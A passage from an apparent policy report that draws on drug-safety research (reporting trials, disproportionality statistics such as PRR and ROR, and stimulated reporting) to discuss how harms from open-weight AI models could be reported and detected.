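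Letters would be the easiest remedy to copy, because they are cheap and can go to everyone. Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011), in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, tested them in all 151 primary care units of one Swedish region. They sent a one-page letter three times in a year to every doctor and nurse in 77 units and nothing to the other 74. Shalviri and colleagues pooled this trial with a similar one using emails. The pooled result is compatible with anything from halving the number of reports to almost quadrupling it, and nobody knows how many recipients read the messages.

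The evidence on money is just as unclear. One Chinese hospital paid staff 20 yuan for each report and fined them 50 yuan for each reaction they failed to report. The fines depended on pharmacists searching patients' charts for missed cases, and few reporting systems have that kind of fuller count to check reports against. Reports rose steeply in most of the incentive studies, but other changes during those years could have contributed.

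Shalviri and colleagues also looked for false reports, a possible harm of these remedies, and found that none of the 15 studies had counted them. They consider this a particular concern with rewards and fines, since people may start to report for the money. It matters for the other remedies too, because a threefold rise in reports may mean that people are reporting three times as many real harms, or partly that they have become less careful about what they send.

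### One trial in detail

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) reported the largest effect among the education trials. The trial included all 6,451 doctors in northern Portugal's public health service and divided the region into 15 clusters, each built around a main hospital. A computer randomly assigned four clusters, with 1,388 doctors, to the education programme and the other 11 to a control group that carried on as usual. Randomising whole clusters reduced the risk that doctors who had attended a session would pass on what they had learned to colleagues in the control group.

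Between March and July 2004, the team visited hospitals and health centres and gave a one-hour session to groups of 10 to 20 doctors at their weekly staff meetings. They first explained the harm drug reactions cause and how the reporting system depends on doctors. They then addressed the attitudes that an earlier study in the region had linked to not reporting, and stressed that the form takes five minutes. Most attendees also received a reminder card that looked like the report form.

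Before the visits, doctors in the programme group sent 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors per year, or about one for every 130 doctors. Over the 13 to 16 months of follow-up, Figueiras and colleagues attributed an additional 90 reports per 1,000 doctors per year to the programme (95% confidence interval 55 to 126). That is roughly a tenfold increase, but still only about one report a year for every ten doctors. Fewer than half of the 1,388 doctors attended a session, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

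The trial also offers some evidence on the quality of reports. An expert coded them without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. About 72% of the additional reports described reactions that the drug had probably or definitely caused, almost the same as the 71% before the programme. The share describing unexpected reactions rose from about 21% to 31%, while the share describing serious ones fell from 57% to 33%. (These percentages are calculated from the published rates and are approximate, because the researchers adjusted the increases for differences between the groups and the starting rates are based on few reports.) The doctors therefore seem to have become more willing to report less serious reactions, without sending more cases in which the drug was unlikely to be the cause. After adjustment, there were still about six times as many serious reports as before.

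The difference between the groups was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for twelve months, longer than in most of the other trials. But only four clusters received the programme, and they started with somewhat lower reporting rates than the controls. The programme also combined an argument, a card and a form, so the trial can't show which of them worked, or whether the programme worked by changing attitudes.

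### Collecting cases instead of asking for them

The regional drug safety centre in northern Portugal went on to try several other methods, and *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Santos and Cruz-Correia, 2016) compares their costs. The first round of workshops brought in 265 additional reports over two years, at about €20 each. A second round in 2007 cost €124 per additional report, and the centre received fewer reports of serious and unexpected reactions after it than before. The organisers found people less receptive this time because they already knew the subject and did not think they needed another workshop.

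After links to an online reporting form were added to hospitals' electronic records, 136 additional reports came in at a cost of about €16 each, and the links cost nothing to maintain. But reporting in the region was already rising, and a statistical test could not distinguish the links' effect from that trend.

The cheapest method, at about €2 per report, required almost no persuasion. The centre's staff regularly visited three hospital allergy departments, filled in a form for each suspected drug reaction and had the doctor sign it. This produced 321 reports with only four doctors taking part. Because every patient came from an allergy clinic, the reports over-represent one kind of reaction. The centre hoped to correct this by adding other departments, such as oncology.

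In the Swiss study from the Cochrane review, the ward pharmacist similarly joined daily rounds, interviewed patients and read their charts. Units with the pharmacist recorded 15.5 harmful drug events per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 1.4 in units that relied on doctors and nurses to report. The pharmacist personally found some of these events, so the elevenfold difference does not mean that the doctors and nurses had changed their habits. Both methods are closer to active surveillance than to better passive reporting, and they work because the cases already pass through a place where somebody can look for them.

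### Four people who might report harm from AI

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness that AI makes mistakes. Many respondents said they checked what the AI told them, for instance against other websites. Checking protects users, but it may also leave them with nothing to complain about. Users who regard errors as normal may also think a dangerous answer is not worth reporting, much as English doctors did with side effects already on the label.

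Her main barrier is probably not knowing that anybody wants the report or where to send it, which Al Dweik and colleagues also found among patients. Even hosted products give her little guidance on this. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that the preset categories in the feedback forms it examined always covered output quality but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put harm in a separate "Report" option that users might not think to look for. A person who runs a downloaded model on her own laptop may have no feedback button at all, unless the developer of the software that runs the model has added one.

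A better form would help once someone had decided to report. In *WeAudit* (2025), researchers gave 45 users a structured form for describing harmful AI output, and 31 said it helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. Professionals who build AI systems found the answers useful, especially the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, and some also wanted a severity scale. Other people who read the reports understood the complaint about 80% of the time. But these users had joined a study to examine AI output, so the result doesn't show how many people would fill in such a form unprompted. A trial that counted reports with and without the form would measure that, as the Portuguese trial did for doctors.

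Education has the strongest evidence in medicine but is the hardest remedy to transfer to users of open-weight models. Figueiras and colleagues had a complete list of the doctors in a region, could visit them at their weekly meetings, and were appealing to people with a professional duty of care to their patients, yet more than half of the doctors did not attend. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model, and most of those people owe no professional duty to anyone it might harm.

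Attitudes mostly don't explain why victims who never used the model fail to report it. Diffidence or lethargy can't be what stops a rejected job applicant from reporting a model she has never heard of. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself knows she has been harmed and probably guesses that AI was used, but she can't tell which model produced it. She probably wants the image taken down first, which a report to the model's developer would not achieve, and she may not want to show it to another stranger. The closest parallel in the patient studies is a parent reporting a child's drug reaction, but the parent at least knows which drug the child took.

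Every study in the Cochrane review was aimed at health professionals, so none tested a remedy for someone in her position. The allergy clinic's method comes closest: trained staff go where cases already arrive and write the reports themselves. For fake images, those staff might work at a victims' helpline or a platform's complaints desk. They could have the form ready and know where to send it, but they would still need some way to identify the model.

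A downstream developer looks more like the doctors in the trials. She has technical knowledge and a product to watch over, and is much easier to find than an anonymous user. Incentives are more likely to be what keeps her from reporting. A report may mean admitting that her own product hurt somebody, and it may alarm customers or lead to a lawsuit. She may also be unsure whether the fault came from the original model or from her own fine-tuning, which resembles the insecurity on Inman's list. If she used a hosted model, she would have to complain to the provider to get a fault in the model itself corrected, but with open weights she can retrain the model, add a filter or switch to another one, and the original developer may never hear about the fault.

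Training might reduce uncertainty about causes, but it would not remove the commercial reasons for silence. Rewards and fines address those reasons directly, though the evidence for them is very weak, and the Chinese hospital could impose fines only because it had charts to check. A legal duty alone may not be enough either, since the Swiss hospitals had one and still reported very few cases. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews and a survey to study developers' concerns and practices. Such work can show what developers worry about, but it has the same limits as the medical surveys and can't count the failures developers noticed but did not report.

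Security and child-protection analysts have the fewest of Inman's problems, because finding and documenting harm is their job. Ignorance and lethargy are unlikely to stop them. They are more likely to face legal risk or have no obvious place to send a report. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where the organisers challenged hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The paper says that a lack of disclosure channels and of protection for researchers has held back this kind of testing, whereas hackers who report ordinary software vulnerabilities through established programmes have some protection against prosecution. The organisers also had to decide whether a bad output was evidence of a systematic flaw or a single failure. A security analyst can often settle that by running the downloaded model many times, which an ordinary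 user is unlikely to do.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and finds that reporters struggle to identify the right one and often have to send the same information to several. It also identifies a need for guidance on strict-liability cases, in which a person can break the law regardless of intent. The most likely example is sexual images of children, because in many countries an analyst who generates or keeps them as evidence may be committing a crime. The analyst may have to leave out the prompt and output that the developer needs to reproduce the fault. A shared form would spare analysts some duplicate work, and the discharge form in the Cochrane review gives weak support for making reports easier to complete. None of the 15 studies tested legal protection, which is probably what these analysts need most.

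## Statistical methods for finding a signal in incomplete reports

Even the best of these remedies would leave many harms unreported. Drug regulators can still learn from the reports they have by comparing them with each other. If 10% of the reports about one drug concern liver failure, and only 2% of the reports about other drugs do, the first drug deserves a closer look. Statisticians call this pattern disproportionality. Looking for it is most useful when there are too many reports for anyone to read. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected drug reactions, held about 10 million reports by 2016, according to *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016), a presentation from the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

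### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose an authority has 10,000 reports of harm from AI models. Two hundred concern Model X, and 20 of those describe a particular harm, H. The other 9,800 reports concern other models, and 196 of them describe H. (All the figures about AI models in this example are invented.)

| | Harm H | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
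| All other models | c = 196 | d = 9,604 | 9,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides H's share of Model X's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 200) / (196 / 9,800) = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. For each row, it divides the reports about H by the reports about everything else:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = (20 × 9,604) / (180 × 196) ≈ 5.4

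The two are close when H makes up a small share of the reports. For both, a value of 1 means that H is no more common among Model X's reports than among the others.

A ratio of 5 could still be a coincidence, especially if it rests on few reports. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if model and harm were unrelated. It equals N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)], where N is the total number of reports, and is about 59 here. If model and harm were unrelated, the statistic would exceed 4 in fewer than one comparison in twenty.

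*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) combines these measures into a screening rule. A drug-reaction pair counts as a signal if it has at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Model X easily meets all three criteria.

The rule produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998 from Yellow Card reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. Of these signals, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, so the method does pick out real reactions. Another 13% were probably effects of the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

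A narrower comparison group can reduce the risk of mistaking a symptom of the disease for a side effect of the drug. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib*, a study of two arthritis drugs, compares reports about each drug only with other reports about people with rheumatoid arthritis. Joint pain is common in both sets of reports, so it does not produce a signal by itself. Similarly, a model that people mostly use for programming will attract reports of insecure code, so an authority might compare it only with other programming models.

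### Why missing reports can cancel out

Underreporting does less damage to these ratios than to a simple count. Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of harms in the four cells of the table. Suppose that the chance of a harm being reported is a product factor multiplied by an event factor. The product factor is p for Model X and p′ for other models, and the event factor is q for H and q′ for other harms. The reports received are then:

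a = pqA, b = pq′B, c = p′qC, d = p′q′D

and the reporting odds ratio is:

ROR = ad / bc = (pqA × p′q′D) / (pq′B × p′qC) = AD / BC

Each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so all four cancel. Even if Model X's users are half as likely to report as other people, and everyone is ten times as likely to report H as other harms, the ratio is the same as if every harm had been reported. In the PRR, the two product factors cancel exactly, but the event factors cancel only approximately, and only when H is a small share of the reports.

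The cancellation fails if reporting depends on the combination of model and harm. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about Model X causing H, and people who suffer that harm from that model become k times as likely to report it. Only a changes, from pqA to kpqA, so the ROR becomes k × AD / BC. If k is 5, a model with no special tendency to cause H will have an ROR of 5, and no one could tell it from a dangerous model using the four counts alone. Publicity that makes people report every problem with Model X more often does cancel, because it multiplies a and b by the same factor. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that changes in disproportionality are less sensitive to general publicity about a product than changes in the number of reports are.

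Even without publicity, reporting rates can depend on the particular pairing of drug and reaction. The English doctors in Martin and colleagues' study said they were about three times as likely to report a serious reaction if it was not on the drug's label. Whether a reaction is on the label depends on the drug and the reaction together, so k was about 3 for serious unlabelled reactions. The extra reporting helps regulators notice these reactions, but also makes them look more disproportionate than they are.

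Using a single factor for "other harms" and another for "other models" is a simplification, because these categories are also mixtures. If most of Model X's other harms are kinds that people rarely report, b will be too small and the ratio too high.

### When reports lose the model's name

The cancellation also assumes that whoever receives a report knows which model it concerns. With an open-weight model, the person reporting may know only the name of an app, or nothing at all. Suppose that 95% of the reports about Model X lose the model's name, and the authority files them with the comparison group:

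| | Harm H | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All other models, and unnamed models | 215 | 9,775 | 9,990 |

The PRR is (1 / 10) / (215 / 9,990), or about 4.65. It has barely changed, because the loss affected reports of H and of other harms equally. But the pairing now fails the screening rule, because only one case remains and the rule requires three, and chi-squared has fallen from 59 to 2.9. People have reported the harm as often as before, but too few of their reports name Model X to distinguish the association from chance.

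If each of the 20 reports of H independently has a 5% chance of keeping the name, one report keeps it on average, but there is a 36% chance that none does and only about an 8% chance that three or more do.

The authority could leave out the unnamed reports instead of adding them to the comparison group. That would restore the PRR to 5 but still leave only one case. It could also treat "model unknown" as a product. That product would have 190 reports, 19 of them about H, which would produce a strong signal. The authority would then know to look for an unidentified model that causes H. This works here only because the reports about every other model still name it. In practice, the unnamed group would contain reports about many models, and one model's fault might not stand out.

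Recovering even some of the model names would help. If 85% of the reports lacked the name instead of 95%, about 30 reports would still name Model X, three of them about H, and Model X would just meet the rule. Fingerprints and lineage tools, which can sometimes identify a model or its ancestor, may therefore help this kind of screening more than better statistics would.

### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

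Small counts often produce extreme ratios. If an authority expects 0.01 reports of a rare harm and receives one, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100, even though that one report could be mistaken. Shrinkage methods adjust such ratios towards a more ordinary value, with the largest adjustments when there are few reports.

The information component (IC) starts from E, the number of reports that one would expect if model and harm were unrelated, which is (a + b)(a + c) / N. A common version adds a half to both the observed and the expected number:

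IC = log₂[(a + ½) / (E + ½)]

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. With all names intact, Model X has 20 reports of H against an expected 4.32, a ratio of 4.6. The IC is 2.1, equivalent to a ratio of about 4.3. After the names are lost, it has 1 report against an expected 0.216. The ratio is still 4.6, but the IC falls to 1.1, equivalent to a ratio of about 2.1. A pairing usually counts as a signal if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, written IC₀₂₅, is above zero. Losing the names lowers IC₀₂₅ from about 1.4 to −2.7.

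The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) uses the whole database to determine how much to shrink each ratio of observed to expected reports. The software calculates this ratio for every pairing of product and event, and estimates how widely the ratios vary. It then combines that estimate with the reports about one pairing to get a range of plausible ratios for it. The EBGM is the geometric mean of this range. Analysts often require the range's lower bound, EB₀₅, to be at least 2 before they treat the pairing as a signal.

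Published formulas for the EBGM need checking before use. *Data mining and safety analysis of dual orexin receptor antagonists (DORAs)*, a study of sleeping pills, gives the EBGM as the plain ratio of observed to expected reports, with no shrinkage.

Shrinkage can slow detection. *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, a study of two allergy drugs, reports that the PRR and ROR are prone to false positives in small samples, while the Bayesian methods (IC and EBGM) reduce these but may delay a signal. Shrinkage also can't make up for reports that have lost the model's name. It lowers Model X's score because so few reports still name it, which is the correct response to weak evidence but doesn't help find the missing reports.

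### Which derivatives to count together

Somebody has to decide what counts as Model X before filling in the table. If its 200 reports are spread evenly over 20 derivatives, each derivative has 10 reports, including one of H, and none passes the screening rule. The signal reappears when all 20 are counted as one base model.

Grouping can also hide a fault. Suppose a family of derivatives has 1,000 reports, 24 of them about H, and the rest of the database has 9,000 reports, 180 of them about H. The family's PRR is 0.024 / 0.02 = 1.2, which is unremarkable. But four of the 24 cases come from one derivative with only 10 reports. Compared with everything else in the database, that derivative has a PRR of about 20 and satisfies the rule. The problem may lie in its fine-tuning, and a search by base model alone would miss it.

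Drug regulators face the same choice with medical terms. They can count narrow diagnoses separately or combine them into broader groups. The EMA guideline recommends using fairly narrow terms and says that no formal set of broader groups has proved better. But it allows analysts to combine terms that someone reporting a single case could not reasonably be expected to tell apart. That suggests grouping two compressed copies of the same model, which most users would not distinguish, but counting a derivative retrained for another purpose separately.

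For AI, it seems sensible to screen reports for both the derivative and the base model. A fault inherited from the base model should appear across the models derived from it, while a fault introduced later should be concentrated in one derivative and any models built on it. Doing both produces more false alarms. It also requires that reports name the derivative and that there be a record of which models it came from. Hubs could supply some of that record.

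Splitting reports by who was harmed can also help. Dai, Raji and colleagues give an example in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026). Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through individual cases, and later analysis of reports to VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system, suggested that the risk was limited to younger men. They argue that breaking down the reports by demographic group could have confirmed this sooner. According to EMA's guideline, such subgroups improve detection in large international databases but may not help in small ones.

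### How one product can hide another

Disproportionality depends on the comparison group as much as on the product in question. If Model X's reports stay the same but news coverage of another model, Y, prompts 800 extra reports of H about Y, the comparison group then has 996 reports of H among 10,600, or 9.4%. Model X's PRR drops from 5 to 0.10 / 0.094, or about 1.06, and its signal disappears even though Model X is as dangerous as before, an effect called masking.

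An analyst can check for masking by removing the heavily reported product and calculating the ratios again. Candore says that EMA similarly leaves out reports from lawsuits when it calculates the ROR in EudraVigilance, though its assessors still use those reports when they evaluate a signal.

Masking is harder to remove when the whole comparison group has the same fault. The EMA warns in its guideline that an analysis restricted to the main users of a class of medicines may miss effects shared by the entire class. Similarly, an analysis of reports about image generators alone could miss that they produce fake sexual images, because no generator would look unusual next to the others.

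A developer that collects reports only about its own models has no comparison group if it has released just one. If it has released several, it can compare them with each other, but a fault that entered all of them through the same training data will not stand out. *Criteria Revision and Performance Comparison of Three Methods of Signal Detection* (Matsushita, Kuroda and colleagues, 2007) points out that statisticians developed these methods on regulators' databases, which contain far more reports than a single drug manufacturer holds. An open-weight developer with 30 reports would have little use for a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) unless it could compare them with reports about other companies' models.

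### How well the methods find known drug reactions

Researchers test these methods by checking whether they flag reactions that are already on drug labels. Sensitivity is the share of known reactions that a method flags. Precision is the share of flagged drug-reaction pairs that are known reactions. A method with low sensitivity misses dangers, and one with low precision wastes investigators' time.

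The results below are for EudraVigilance and count a signal when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the reporting odds ratio (ROR) is above 1. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) applied this rule separately to five regions of the world and counted a signal if any one region met it. It considered only events on a list of important medical events.

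| Test | Minimum reports | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candore | 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Candore | 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Candore and colleagues, all listed reactions | 3 | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| Candore and colleagues, all listed reactions | 5 | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| Candore and colleagues, reactions identified or confirmed after marketing | 3 | 28.0% | 3.0% |
| Candore and colleagues, reactions identified or confirmed after marketing | 5 | 25.7% | 4.2% |

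The fall in sensitivity from about 40% to about 12% does not mean that the method got worse. EMA's guideline warns that these figures depend on which known reactions the researchers choose and change as reports accumulate, so they are best for comparing methods on the same data at the same time. Precision also looks worse than it is, because any flagged pairing missing from the reference list counts as a false alarm, even if it is a real reaction that nobody has confirmed yet. In the last two rows, well-known reactions from earlier clinical trials count as false alarms too. But undiscovered reactions probably explain few of the false alarms, since two experienced assessors reviewed 40 of them and found none that deserved further investigation.

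Missing reports seem to limit sensitivity more than the statistical methods do. Candore and colleagues found that 81% of the reactions listed on drug labels had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, so no statistical method could have flagged them. Of the remaining 19%, the method with a five-report minimum flagged about 59% (11.2 / 19). Some of the missing 81% may have been reported under closely related terms, because the researchers counted only exact matches of medical terms and a doctor might have chosen a different one for the same reaction.

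The choice of statistic matters little. Candore's presentation compares versions of the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM across several databases. None was best at both sensitivity and precision, and the ROR could match all the others with suitable thresholds. Changing the thresholds made a bigger difference. Requiring more reports removed many false alarms with little loss of sensitivity, while requiring a higher ratio missed real reactions and removed relatively few false alarms. EMA therefore requires five reports for most drugs but only three for those under additional monitoring, which include many new products.

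It also matters to a safety authority whether the statistics give earlier warning than its usual methods. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) looked back at 405 important reactions that had been added to drug labels between September 2003 and March 2007. A screening rule based on the PRR would have flagged 217 of them (53.6%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods did. It would have flagged 79 later than they did and missed the other 109 during the study period.

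The 2.45-year average covers only the reactions found early, and it counts from the date the software would have flagged each one, not the date anyone would have been convinced. The extra work was considerable but not unreasonable. The rule produced 1,561 signals that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction found early. EMA concluded that regulators should use the statistics in addition to their established methods.

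Adding reports can produce more signals without making these methods much more accurate. Since November 2017, EU law has required companies and national authorities to submit reports of non-serious reactions as well as serious ones. Candore and colleagues found that including the non-serious reports increased the number of signals by 5.5%. When they made the added reports meaningless by pairing the same drugs and reactions at random, the number of signals still rose by 4.4%. The real reports raised sensitivity from 10.8% to 11.2% and left precision unchanged, so the information in them had some value, but much of the increase in signals came simply from having more reports.

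The same change removed 1,337 existing signals, 148 of them for the arthritis drug etanercept. Minor complaints about a drug can remove a signal by lowering the share of its reports that concern something serious. An AI reporting system that mixed injuries with complaints about rude or slow chatbots would run the same risk. Such a system would do better to record severity and also analyse serious harms separately.

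### What a high ratio does not establish

The PRR is calculated without data on how much each model was used, so it can't give a rate, and a PRR of 5 does not mean that Model X causes H five times as often as other models. Suppose Model X's developer fixes an unrelated fault that accounted for 100 of the model's 180 reports of other harms. Model X is now safer, but H makes up 20 of its remaining 100 reports, so the PRR rises from 5 to 10. A model that causes every kind of harm ten times as often as its competitors may still have a PRR of 1 for every harm, if each makes up an ordinary share of its reports.

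EMA's guideline cites research showing that drugs with higher disproportionality ratios tend to have higher relative risks in epidemiological studies, which do measure exposure. This makes the ratio a reasonable guide to what to investigate first.

A statistical signal also can't prove cause. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, an analysis of brain cancer drugs in two databases, treats its signals as hypotheses, not as measures of risk or evidence that a drug caused the event. After the software flags a pairing of drug and event, an assessor reads the reports and may look for other data.

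Comparisons are least useful for deliberate misuse. EMA's guideline excludes overdose, abuse and medication errors from comparisons between medicines because the circumstances behind these labels vary from product to product, so EMA considers such comparisons unnecessary and potentially misleading. Reports that somebody used a model to run a scam present the same difficulty, since the model's involvement is part of the event. A high share of such reports for one model may show only that scammers prefer it, perhaps because it is free or runs on a cheap computer. That preference is useful to know, but it does not show that the model is better at fraud than its competitors.

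### Events that need only one report

Drug regulators keep a list of events that they examine regardless of the statistics, because a rule that requires three cases is a poor way to detect a harm that should never happen. According to EMA's *Signal management*, these designated medical events are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, counted 62 items when EMA published the list, including anaphylactic shock, blindness and liver failure. EMA's broader list of important medical events, which it uses to narrow the statistical search, had nearly 8,000 terms.

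Conditions are on the short list partly because they are severe and partly because drugs often cause them. If drugs cause most cases of a condition, a single report of it after somebody takes a drug is fairly strong evidence that the drug was responsible. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. A single heart attack in an elderly patient, for example, is very serious but may have nothing to do with the patient's medicine.

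Candore's figures support having such a list. Among pairings that the ROR had not flagged, about 14% of those involving listed events were known reactions, roughly the same precision as the ROR itself. For fatal pairings, the figure was only about 2%, since sick people die for many reasons. When EMA combined the statistics with clinical criteria like these, the number of pairings highlighted for review fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. The signal counts are small, but they suggest that adding clinical judgment can help find more signals without increasing the workload.

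An equivalent list for AI would need events that are both grave and hard to explain without a model. Candidates include a model producing usable instructions for a mass-casualty weapon or generating sexual images of children in response to an ordinary request. A suicide is just as grave, but most suicides have nothing to do with AI, so a report would need to show more than that the person used a chatbot. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged the suicide would be enough.

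Single reports may be more informative for open-weight models than for drugs. If a reaction returns when a patient takes a drug again, assessors treat this as evidence that the drug caused it, but nobody would deliberately repeat a life-threatening reaction. An analyst with the same model file, settings and prompt can repeat a dangerous output as often as needed without exposing the victim to it again. This can confirm that the model produces the output, but not that the output caused the injury. When the output can be reproduced, one well-documented report could be more useful than a high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) based on 20 vague reports.

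### The state of AI incident data

It is unclear whether anyone has run a disproportionality analysis on AI incident reports. Existing public databases are poorly suited to it. Dai and colleagues explain that these databases mostly collect news events involving any AI system, often cases of misuse, and allow little more than rough tallies by type of harm and severity. The entries are not a sample of what users experienced with particular models. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that collected individual reports about an AI system and combined them to evaluate it.

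The database's self-driving incidents, which Abraham and colleagues compared with California's collision reports, illustrate the problem of small numbers. There are at most four incidents a month, so dividing them by manufacturer and then by type of failure would leave many cells of the table empty. A disproportionality analysis might also mainly reflect which companies journalists like to write about, since press attention to one company's particular failure is a reporting bias that doesn't cancel.

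Dai and colleagues describe related work that looks for disproportionate harm among groups of people instead of products. In their hypothetical example, a non-profit collects complaints from people who applied to one bank for loans, and looks for a demographic group that suffers harm at an unusually high rate. The method requires assumptions about how much the willingness to report can differ between groups. Complainants don't need to name the model, because every complaint concerns the same bank's algorithm. Collecting reports by employer might work the same way for rejected job applicants. They know where they applied, even if they have never heard of the model, and a cluster of complaints about one employer would give an investigator a place to start looking for the model.

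## How publicity and growing use change the number of reports

The number of harm reports a developer receives can double in a year without the model becoming more dangerous, because more people may be using it or a news story may have prompted more of them to report. Disproportionality can't show whether the model has become more dangerous, because it doesn't account for how much people use each model. A rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or lawsuits rather than more harm is called stimulated reporting. Drug researchers have mostly looked for it by comparing the number of reports before and after an event.

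### The Weber effect

The simplest event that changes the number of reports is a drug's launch. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports about a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for two years after a drug's launch and then fell. He attributed the fall to mild and trivial reactions, and noted that reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant from year to year. British guidelines at the time also told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years. Researchers call the rise and fall the Weber effect and often cite it as a weakness of reporting databases, though Weber's own account was narrower.

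Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, looked for the same pattern in FAERS, the American database. They took 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and counted 334,984 reports that named one of them as the main suspect. On average, quarterly counts climbed for about the first three quarters and then stayed roughly level. For 42 drugs they could also follow the trend from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth, when the Weber effect predicts a decline. Reports clearly fell for six drugs, clearly rose for 14 and showed no clear trend for the other 22.

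This is good evidence against a general two-year peak in the number of reports, but weaker evidence about how readily people report. Hoffman and colleagues had no figures on use. If the number of patients taking a drug doubles by its fourth year and the number of reports stays level, each patient has become half as likely to generate a report. They also included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, which may have left out some that attracted brief attention and then faded. Most of them worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analyses FAERS data and announced that the study "debunks" the Weber effect (AdverseEvents, 2014). But Hoffman and colleagues cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect.

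Later research suggests that the pattern depends on the drug. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, found a peak in reports at the end of the second year for only one of them. Developers therefore have no standard curve they could use to correct for a model's age.

### What happens after a warning

*Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies that found reports rose after a warning or news coverage. In Italy, three out of four official warnings led to more reports. American reports of muscle breakdown on statins increased greatly after an alert about one statin, cerivastatin. In Australia, the reporting odds ratio for a sleeping pill and strange night-time behaviour rose after media coverage. But the studies generally covered a single drug or group of drugs, which researchers may have chosen because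 something striking had happened.

Hoffman and colleagues compared the number of reports about 100 drugs in the two quarters before an FDA alert with the number in the two quarters after it. Where they could, they also compared four quarters on each side. For 43 of the drugs, they repeated the comparison around a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. If alerts stimulate reports, reports should increase more after the real alerts than after the sham ones.

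| Comparison | Median change, real alert | Median change, sham alert |
|---|---|---|
| All reports about the drug, two quarters (43 drugs) | +1% | +9% |
| All reports about the drug, four quarters (43 drugs) | +5% | +30% |
| Reports of the reaction in the alert, two quarters (61 pairs) | −3% | 0% |
| Reports of the reaction in the alert, four quarters (61 pairs) | −4.8% | +59.3% |

Reports did not increase more after real alerts than after sham ones. Over the shorter period, they rose by at least half for seven of the 43 drugs after a real alert and for seven after a sham one. Without the sham alerts for comparison, the seven increases after real alerts would have looked like convincing examples of stimulated reporting.

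However, the study probably understates the effect of alerts. It leaves out the quarter in which the FDA issued the alert, so it would miss a burst of reports lasting a few weeks. The sham dates are also a questionable control, because the FDA may well issue an alert about a reaction because reports of it have been increasing. The 59% rise around the sham dates would then partly be the rise that led to the alert. A warning can also reduce prescribing, so the number of reports may stay level while reports per patient increase. The study makes a large, general surge after alerts unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

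Legal changes and other demands on reporters' time can also affect the number of reports. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of ADHD drugs, attributes a rise in reports between 2017 and 2018 to the European law that made companies submit non-serious reactions. It suggests that reports fell between 2021 and 2022 because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar products, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the spillover effect. A scandal about one image generator could likewise increase reports about others.

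### Thyroxine and dabigatran

In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, New Zealand's main brand of the thyroid hormone thyroxine, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the tablets looked different. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) found that New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, it received more than 1,400, roughly a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate. *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (Faasse and colleagues, 2012) found that reports increased after television news items about the tablets, especially reports of symptoms the items had mentioned.

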